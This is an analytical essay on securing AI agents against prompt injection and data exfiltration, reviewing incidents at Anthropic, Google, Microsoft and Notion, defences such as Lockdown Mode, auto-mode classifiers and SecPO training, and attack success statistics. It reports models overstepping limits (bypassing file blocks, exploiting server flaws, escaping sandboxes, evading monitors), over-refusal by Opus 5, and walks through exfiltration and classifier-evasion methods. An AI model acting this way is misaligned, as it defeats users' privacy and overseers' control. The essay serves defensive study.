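This works only for secrets that an agent can use without reading. The assistant can't answer the accountant's email unless the model reads it. So for the contents of emails and files, which are usually what the user most wants to protect, security depends on controlling how data can leave.

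### The approved address that accepted stolen files

Cowork's virtual machine can send traffic only to approved domains. One of them has to be Anthropic's API, through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't function without it. The API also stores files for any customer. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor used this to get files out, Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. A malicious document in the user's folder led Claude to upload the user's other files to an Anthropic account belonging to the attacker. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy that enforces the list had let the files through because their destination was approved.

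Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. It therefore added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that inspects traffic to the API and forwards only requests carrying that machine's own session token. The proxy rejects an upload to someone else's account because the upload needs that account's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

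Google made a more obvious mistake with Antigravity, its coding tool. In November 2025 PromptArmor found that the tool's default list of approved sites included a public service where anyone can record incoming requests. Willison pointed out that attackers could use it to collect stolen data.

A developer drawing up such a list therefore has to check whether a stranger could read what is sent to each address. Many popular sites fail this test because their business is hosting content for strangers. Even a short list of large, respectable companies may still leave an easy way for private data to reach strangers.

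The proxy that failed at Anthropic was the part its engineers had written themselves. The virtual machine software and the container system did not fail, which Anthropic attributes to the years of attacks they had already faced.

### A gap in the rule about web addresses

Anthropic set a different kind of rule for Claude's web-reading tool, which was supposed to open an address only if the user had typed it or Claude's search tool had returned it. If an attacker told Claude to add the user's details to a web address and open it, the tool should refuse because Claude had put the address together itself, even if Claude was convinced it should go ahead.

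Willison had admired this design, but in July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in it. The tool also opened links on pages it had already read. A site's owner could choose those links and learn information from which ones Claude opened, even though Claude never wrote a URL itself. Paul used this to extract the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude remembered from earlier conversations.

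This is a side channel like those CaMeL's designers had described. Anthropic fixed the tool by removing its ability to follow links from pages it has read. It did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. The fix makes the tool less useful, since people find much of what they want on the web by following links. Claude now has to find the next page through a search or get the address from the user.

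A tool that seems only to read data can also send it out. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram showed that the search tool in Notion, an app for notes and documents, accepted whole web addresses as well as search terms. A malicious PDF could make Notion's agent leak a company's client list by putting it in a web address and passing that address to the search tool.

### Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a company's emails, chats and files, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to get data out of it. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a flaw, later known as EchoLeak, that allowed what it called the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, which works without the victim clicking on anything.

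More leaks followed in 2026. In May, Willison described one in Copilot Cowork, a related product that could email its own user without asking for approval. Opening one of these emails could load images from outside sites, and the image requests could pass an attacker links to the user's files. In June, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, warned of a flaw that exposed emails, files and one-time login codes. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered another leak, which the security company Varonis had found and Microsoft had patched.

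The latest disclosure, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), came on December 3 and described three more zero-click leaks that Cato Networks had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker only had to send an email, which Copilot would retrieve when the user made a legitimate request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft had closed all three by November 15, and Cato knew of no real attacks. The data left by a different route in each case, and a documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

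Researchers demonstrated all seven leaks, and nothing in these reports indicates that criminals used any of them first. Still, seven leaks in a year and a half, three of them found by one company, suggest that Microsoft doesn't have a complete list of the ways data can leave. Copilot's features for displaying images, saving files and running code could each be used to leak data.

### Lockdown Mode

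OpenAI has tried closing many exits at once. It introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal ChatGPT accounts in June. Ordinary software enforces the limits. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what changes:

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be missing or out of date |
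| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but can still generate them |
| Deep research, which writes long reports from web sources | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
| Files for data analysis | No downloads, though users can still upload files |
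| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |
| Apps in managed company accounts | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex, the coding agent | No change |

Stored pages stop leaks through web addresses because the request never reaches the site. But a stored page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection that could make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. OpenAI also says that Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee that no data will leak. Leaks could still happen through apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or undiscovered techniques.

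For company accounts, OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app make changes unless they can confirm that no attacker will see the effects. Cowork's approved address illustrates the same lesson. The advice is hard to follow because administrators have to know who can see every calendar entry, shared document and comment that ChatGPT might write.

Users lose considerable functionality. Someone with a personal account who wanted help with the email about the tax deadline might get last year's date from a stored page, and would probably have to send the reply themselves.

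### Who has the protection switched on

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that Lockdown Mode is meant for a small group of users with high security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users don't need it.

Willison thought Lockdown Mode looked very good, especially because no AI system decides what to block. But he concluded from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings lack "robust protection against sufficiently determined data exfiltration attacks". Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, responded that the mode isn't meant for everyone, but that the loss of function is worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

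Stuckey's response is compatible with Willison's conclusion. Both positions imply that the default leaves open some exits that OpenAI knows how to close, and the question is whether most people need them closed. Stuckey has a good case where attacks take a lot of work, because an attacker who spends weeks on one victim will pick somebody important. The case is weaker for a malicious web page or a mass email, where each additional victim takes the attacker almost no extra work. People who aren't executives may also not know they are at risk, such as a payroll clerk with access to data that a thief would want.

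OpenAI lists other protections that apply whether or not the mode is on, including one against leaks through web addresses. It also acknowledges that some network features carry risks the industry hasn't fully dealt with, and thinks users should decide whether to accept those risks. It labels these features, including network access for Codex, "Elevated Risk" and plans to remove each label once protections have improved enough.

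Leaving the decision to users works only if they understand what they are choosing. Someone who turns on Lockdown Mode may assume it covers Codex, which it doesn't. Users can also switch the mode off for a single chat. They are most likely to do this when a task needs the live web, and they then browse without the mode's protection against leaks.

### Models that go round restrictions

A boundary also has to hold against the model it confines. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

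In the Antigravity attack, Google's tool blocked access to certain files that often contain access keys. When the file-reading tools failed, the model, Gemini, used a command that printed the contents instead. The attacker's page included instructions to get the keys, but Gemini found this workaround without being told to. The block applied only to particular tools, and it needed to apply to the file itself.

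In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described similar behaviour on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted;
- got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
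- used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-reading tool.

In most of these cases, Claude couldn't finish a task the way it was supposed to and looked for another way instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring.

The link-shortening cases resemble Paul's attack, except that no attacker is involved. A shortened link forwards the request to another address, so a rule that checks only the first address doesn't control where the request ends up.

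More serious incidents had come to light in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, so Claude reached the internet without breaking through a boundary.

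In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported on a review of recent internal evaluations. In tests run inside its sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out to reach something it shouldn't. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. This is good evidence for well-built sandboxes, but Anthropic was reviewing its own work, and an earlier search had missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic had also said in May that Claude models had sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete a task, so the August result doesn't show that escapes never happen.

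Training can make a model less likely to exploit weaknesses in its sandbox. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported results from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

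### Broken boundaries and misplaced ones

Most of these failures came from boundaries in the wrong place. Cowork's proxy sent files only to an approved address, and Copilot Cowork emailed only its own user. The software worked as designed, but its developers had misjudged what an attacker could do within the rules.

Some boundaries did break, including the documented block in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Constantin reports another case in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. The extension starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but Manifold Security found in July 2026 that it didn't check whether the click was real. Another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker exploits a conventional software bug and doesn't need to persuade the model of anything.

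After any leak, though, someone can say that the boundary was in the wrong place, so no leak could disprove the belief that boundaries work. Herley has criticized security claims that no evidence could refute, and this belief is one of them unless developers state in advance what a particular boundary prevents. Anthropic does this when it says that a key kept outside the sandbox can't leak from inside it. One counterexample would refute that claim, but none of the leaks described here is one.

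The claim that Copilot won't leak your email is hard to defend, because Microsoft would need to have found every way data can leave a very large product, including the ways that future features will add. Boundaries have therefore held up best around agents with few tools and few places to send data. OpenAI could bring ChatGPT closer to that, but only by removing live browsing, deep research and agent mode, which are much of the reason people want an agent.

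## The view that better models and automatic checks make the risk small enough

OpenAI intends Lockdown Mode for a small group of users. Everyone else keeps live browsing and agent mode, and relies largely on the model to resist attacks and on automatic checks to catch those that get past it. People who think this is good enough expect attacks to succeed so rarely that the remaining harm is small compared with the agent's value to its user.

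Model-level defences can also help where boundaries don't. A model that is hard to fool has some chance of spotting a wrong tax deadline, or an emergency that a real client has invented to rush the assistant, even if no policy covers the case.

### Prompt injection as a kind of scam

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and concludes that it is unlikely to be fully "solved". OpenAI hopes to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive, until people can trust the agent as they would trust "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

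This view is a sensible reply to anyone who demands perfection, since companies give employees email accounts even though some fall for scams. But employees don't all fall for the same trick, whereas every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. On the other hand, OpenAI can update every copy when it learns of an attack, which nobody can do with people. The risk therefore depends a lot on whether OpenAI or a criminal finds the attack first.

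OpenAI tries to be first by training a language model to attack its own agent:

1. The attacking model proposes an injection, such as the text of an email.
2. A simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model according to how well it scores, makes the attacking model better at finding injections that work.
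5. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the successful attacks, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. The retrained agent then becomes the next target.

In one demonstration, the attacking model wrote an email that was already in the user's inbox when the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used the attack to harden Atlas.

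OpenAI's attacking model has an advantage over outside attackers because it has access to reasoning that the company hides from them and can run on a great deal of computing power. It also found kinds of attack that had not come up in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. But OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before and after the retraining, so it's hard to know how much a round of attacks and retraining helps.

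### A second model that checks each action

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code adds a check by a separate model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how it works:

1. When Claude reads a file, a web page or the output of a command, an automatic scan looks for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the text that Claude receives.
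2. Claude requests an action. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no further check. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is a second language model.
3. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same information again and reasons about it before making a final decision.
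5. Claude learns why an action was blocked and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software turns to the user.

The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not the material Claude has read or Claude's explanations of what it is doing. A stranger's text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and Claude's explanations can't influence it. Willison's dual-model pattern protects its privileged model in a similar way. If text on a web page leads Claude to send access keys to an outside site, the classifier can still detect that the user never asked for this. But it often can't tell where a detail came from. If Claude tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked the job up or guessed.

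Anthropic measured the classifier's mistakes on three sets of actions:

| Mistake | First answer only | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowing an action that went beyond what the user wanted (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowing an attempt to send private data out (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic could make auto mode stricter by using only the first answer, but it would then block about one harmless action in twelve. The second look makes the product pleasant to use, but auto mode then misses roughly three times as many leaks.

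The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Agents in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments made much the same mistake when they treated permission for one thing as permission for another.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, wrote artificial attacks on it and shared some of them. The improved version missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. On attacks that Apollo had kept back, it caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. In October 2026 it announced that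 auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### One attempt and a hundred

Published attack success rates for Anthropic's models have fallen a lot within a year. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan for a November 2025 model. VentureBeat reported figures for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Anthropic did so for Opus 4.7 in May. The Japanese site TechFeed summarises results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a newer test.

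| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding tasks | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming test | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Opus 4.8, newer test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
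| Opus 5, newer test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The rows aren't all comparable. Opus 4.8 faced a different test from Opus 4.7, so its worse result on a single attempt doesn't show that it is less secure. Anthropic developed the newer test with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. According to TechFeed, it replaced the Agent Red Teaming test because Claude models had come close to the best possible score. Opus 4.6 has two rows, and anyone who saw only the first would have badly misjudged its safety in a graphical interface.

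The most recent results continue the trend. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic says a later model, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust yet on an external prompt injection test.

It's tempting to work out the risk of repeated attacks from the rate for one. For Opus 4.7, 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would give

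1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Anthropic measured 5–6%. Rounding alone could explain the difference, because a true rate of 0.055% per attempt would round to 0.1% and give about 5.4% after 100 attempts. There are also two other reasons to expect a difference: one would raise the measured figure and the other would lower it.

One is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of every hundred and never succeed in the rest. The average for one attempt is still 0.1%, but a hundred attempts break only about 1% of the scenarios, because the other 99% can't be broken at all. In general, if scenario *i* has success probability *pᵢ* and the attempts within it are independent, the expected share of scenarios broken after *k* attempts is

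1 − average of (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ,

which is never more than 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ᵏ, where *p̄* is the average of the *pᵢ*. So differences between scenarios can only lower the figure for repeated attempts.

The other reason is that an adaptive attacker learns, so the hundredth email may be much better than the first, which raises the figure. The combined effect has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the rate for a single attempt.

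The simple formula can be far off, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that attackers progressed quickly in some scenarios and hardly at all in others.

Which success rate matters also depends on the attacker. If someone sends one email to each of a million users, the rate for a single attempt matters, and a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand successes if all the agents read the email and resemble those tested. Someone who wants a particular executive's mailbox can keep trying, so the rate after many attempts matters more.

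Even the phrase "100 attempts" can mislead. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with new safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could have been much higher.

### Training a model to ignore the attack

Outside the large companies, the strongest published result from training is in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It improves on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that trains a model on emails and documents containing injections. The training makes the model more likely to do what the user asked and less likely to do what the attacker asked.

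Let *x* be an input without an attack and *x*′ the same input with an injection added. Write *G*(*x*′) for the strength of the model's preference for the user's answer, measured as the logarithm of that answer's probability minus the logarithm of the other's. *G*₀ is the same quantity for the original model, before any training. Meta-SecAlign adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ(β[*G*(*x*′) − *G*₀(*x*′)]),

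where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant. The comparison with the original model is there to preserve its other abilities. But the original model tends to obey injections, so its preference is a poor standard to measure against.

Chen and colleagues replace *G*₀(*x*′) with *G*₀(*x*), so they compare the model under attack with what the original model would have done without the attack. They can do this because the trainers add the injections themselves and still have the clean versions.

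Suppose the original model prefers the attacker's answer by 20 when it reads the injection, and prefers the user's answer by 20 when it doesn't. Halfway through training, the model is equally likely to give either answer when it reads the injection, so *G*(*x*′) = 0. With β = 0.1, the old formula gives −log σ(2), or about 0.13, which is low enough that training has little left to correct. The new formula gives −log σ(−2), or about 2.13, so training continues to correct the model, as it should while the model is still as likely to obey the attacker as the user.

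The other improvement is to train on better attacks. For each example, a language model proposes eight injections and a second model judges how well they work. This repeats for thirty rounds, for 240 attempts in all. Chen and colleagues did this with a small Llama model, then reused the attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

They tested the larger model on 80 cases from AgentDojo against an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per case. The attacker succeeded in 7 cases (8.8%), compared with 63 (78.8%) against a version trained with Meta-SecAlign and 65 against the model with no defence. With only 80 cases, the attacker's true success rate against the new version could be from about 4% to 17%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The model also completed as many ordinary tasks as before.

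On a separate set of 1,838 cases with fixed attacks, 140 attacks succeeded (7.6%), compared with 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign. In 75 of those 140 cases, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. The successful injections often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the task.

The training also raised the average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack from about $6 to $35. That would discourage somebody who needed a new attack for every victim, but would do little to deter a thief who expected to get into a bank account or who could use the same email on thousands of people.

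Chen and colleagues don't think prompt injection is solved. Their method assumes that someone has correctly marked which text is trusted, and it teaches the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. But an inbox assistant sometimes has to follow such instructions, and the researchers say that getting a model to reliably follow only those that fit the user's request is an open problem.

They also found that some robust models refuse too much. Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the tasks in AgentDyn, the benchmark in which agents have to change their plans, compared with 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, completed 71.7% with no defence. Unnecessary refusals were a major reason for Opus 5's lower score.

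### No successes in 720 attempts

A test by Trajectory Labs led Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar to speak of defeating the lethal trifecta. The test was carefully designed in some ways. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times on every model. A successful attempt would have meant irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each faced 720 attempts with auto mode on, and no attempt succeeded.

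But the same test is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attack without it. With auto mode and all permission checks turned off, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

OpenAI's results in the test show the effect of automatic checks more clearly. Of 720 attacks, 137 (19.03%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 42 (5.83%) succeeded with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode. A check that prevents more than two-thirds of successful attacks is well worth having, but 42 successes would be far too many for an agent that can move money. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current figure may be different.

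How much can anyone conclude from zero? If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the solution is about 3/*n*, since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. With 720 attempts on a model, the bound is 3/720, or 0.42%.

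However, ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, because a model that recognises an attack the first time will probably recognise it the other nine times. If all ten runs always had the same result, there would be only 72 observations, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4.2%. The appropriate figure is between that and the 0.42% (3/720) that comes from counting every run separately, depending on how much the runs vary. The same calculation for zero successes in 129 browser scenarios gives a bound of about 2.3%.

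Neither bound covers attacks unlike those in the test. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, then used them unchanged on the newer ones. It did not revise any attack after seeing how auto mode responded. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment with Sonnet 4.6, such revision raised the share of scenarios in which the attack worked from under 1% to 96.7%.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

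In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

The researchers adapted known attack methods to each defence and used a lot of computing power to run them. Most of the attacks worked by proposing a text, scoring the result and using the score to write a better one. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to write attacks by hand.

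The defences failed in different ways:

- **Prompts.** Some defences marked certain text with special symbols or repeated the user's request after the untrusted content. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time.
- **Training.** The original Meta-SecAlign went from 2% to 96%.
- **Filters.** Adaptive attacks got past three detectors more than 90% of the time, among them Meta's Prompt Guard. A fourth, PIGuard, did better, at 71%. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text.
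- **Hidden tests.** A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Attackers who knew nothing about it succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked 95%.

People did even better than the programs. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of the tasks, while at least one competitor succeeded in each of them. No single competitor necessarily succeeded in all of them, but a defender whose product is open to the public has to worry about the most successful attacker.

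The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among other places, so this criticism of the companies' approach comes partly from insiders. Nicholas Carlini, one of the lead researchers, also contributed to Anthropic's announcement about auto mode.

One could object that the attackers had unrealistic advantages. They could use large amounts of computing power, and against filters they were given the detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending emails would never see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic attacker, who gets a small number of attempts and learns only whether each attack has worked. PIGuard, which had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. That is still far from zero, though much less than 71%, and the tests weren't the same. Of the five defences that had kept the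 success rate of fixed attacks on that agent near zero, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective against adaptive attacks.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user's request was vague. A user can tell an inbox assistant to send a named file to a named person, to pay the bill in a certain email, or just to deal with an email. The last kind of request was the most vulnerable, and there the agent has to work out what to do from the email's content. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to set specific tasks and avoid telling the agent to take "whatever action is needed". But much of an agent's appeal is that people don't have to spell everything out.

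Today's best models may not fail as badly, because most of the broken defences were short prompts, small classifiers or additions to models that are now out of date. When Chen and colleagues ran the automated search from *The Attacker Moves Second* against their own model, the search succeeded in 8.8% of cases. Training can evidently protect models much better than it did in 2025, even against an attacker who adapts.

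### Anthropic's response to a successful attack

In August 2026 Rehberger got past auto mode in three or four out of five trials for each version of his attack. The earlier result of zero in 720 was still correct, because his attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios.

Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Rehberger, the company said that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, which shouldn't be expected to catch determined attacks built from harmless-looking steps. On this view, the real security boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on network traffic. In early September, Anthropic stopped auto mode from automatically approving several kinds of risky action, though it didn't claim that this would have stopped Rehberger.

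Rehberger thought Anthropic was sending mixed messages by advertising a rate of zero and then declining responsibility for a successful attack. Crosley replies that both statements can be true, and that the mistake was to market the number as a property of the product. Crosley's logic is stronger, but Rehberger's complaint about the message is fair. Willison reported that Cat Wu of Anthropic had said before the announcement that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and a user who heard that would probably not think they needed a sandbox as well. The announcement was more careful, saying that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommending that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

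An agent may try to get around an automatic check even when no attacker is involved. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks that each require something a monitor forbids. The agents knew about the monitor, and with three tries at each task, they attempted to get around it in up to 98% of cases and succeeded in up to 88%. The tasks were designed to create this conflict, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. But when auto mode blocks an action, it tells Claude to look for another way, which works only if Claude looks for a safe one.

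### When a low rate is evidence of security

A success rate can be evidence about attacks outside the test only if the test gave a capable attacker a fair chance to find them. According to Nasr and colleagues, the most researchers can do in an experiment is try hard to break a defence and fail.

By that standard, the 8.8% for SecPO is better evidence than the zero for auto mode. In Chen and colleagues' test, the attacker could revise its attack 800 times against the model being tested, while the attacks on auto mode were prepared for a different target. Anthropic's 5–6% for Opus 4.7 is also informative because it comes from adaptive attempts. A developer who compared only the headline numbers would choose the product with zero. That product may be safer, but the headline numbers aren't good evidence that it is.

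The SecPO test used one automated method on 80 cases, and people may find attacks that it missed. I would take a low rate of successful attacks much more seriously if skilled people who knew how the defence worked had spent weeks trying to beat it, the result counted every target they eventually broke, and the agent still did its job.

 Even then the rate would need a date, because developers update their models and attackers learn from one another.

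Low attack success rates are most useful for predicting how well a model will withstand ordinary attacks. If most criminals send the same few injections to everybody, a model that resists them will protect most people most of the time. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for stopping such attacks, although they broke every detector they tested. Low rates are much less useful for predicting whether an attacker will succeed after picking a valuable target and taking time to experiment.

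Few people who build these defences want to rely on them alone. Anthropic says that protection by the model "will never be 100% effective" and isn't enough by itself. Chen and colleagues say the same of every layer of defence, and note that sandboxes have also failed. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whose September 2026 essay Crosley discusses, says that a sandbox solves only a small part of the problem when an agent needs outside information to be useful, because something still has to judge what crosses the sandbox's boundary.

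## Whether human approval can cover the remaining risk

In many designs, including Meta's Rule of Two and CaMeL, the user may have to judge what crosses the boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 agent systems in use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. It argues that security decisions still need people, but that current designs leave users with either an uncontrolled agent or approval fatigue, in which they pay less attention to each request as requests pile up.

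Software companies have asked users for too many approvals before. Windows Vista made users confirm changes such as installing a program, and people hated it. Computerworld reported in April 2009 that Microsoft was cutting the number of prompts in the next version, partly because of a study of "click fatigue".

### How often people say yes

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August it put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they evidently read some things before agreeing. But they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they think it is unsafe.

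Many users choose not to be asked for approval. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful user couldn't have made an informed choice.

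### One dangerous command

Anthropic also published a controlled study in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode on the same commands.

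| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. For a designer who wants people to cover the risk that automatic checks leave, this result matters more than the comparison of 13.6% with 89% in most reports of the study. Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

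The study has several weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it reported the results in an announcement explaining why it was replacing human approval with auto mode. Even so, Willison found it easy to believe that auto mode works better than constant requests for approval.

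Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### Fatigue or rarity?

Fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they refused only about 17% of them even early in a session. The refusal rate fell to about 5% after fifty or more requests, and that decline looks like fatigue.

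Research on other kinds of checking suggests that people also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Expert radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than they did when they looked at the same images in a session where cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airport security staff have the same difficulty with rare targets, and that the effect is hard to reduce.

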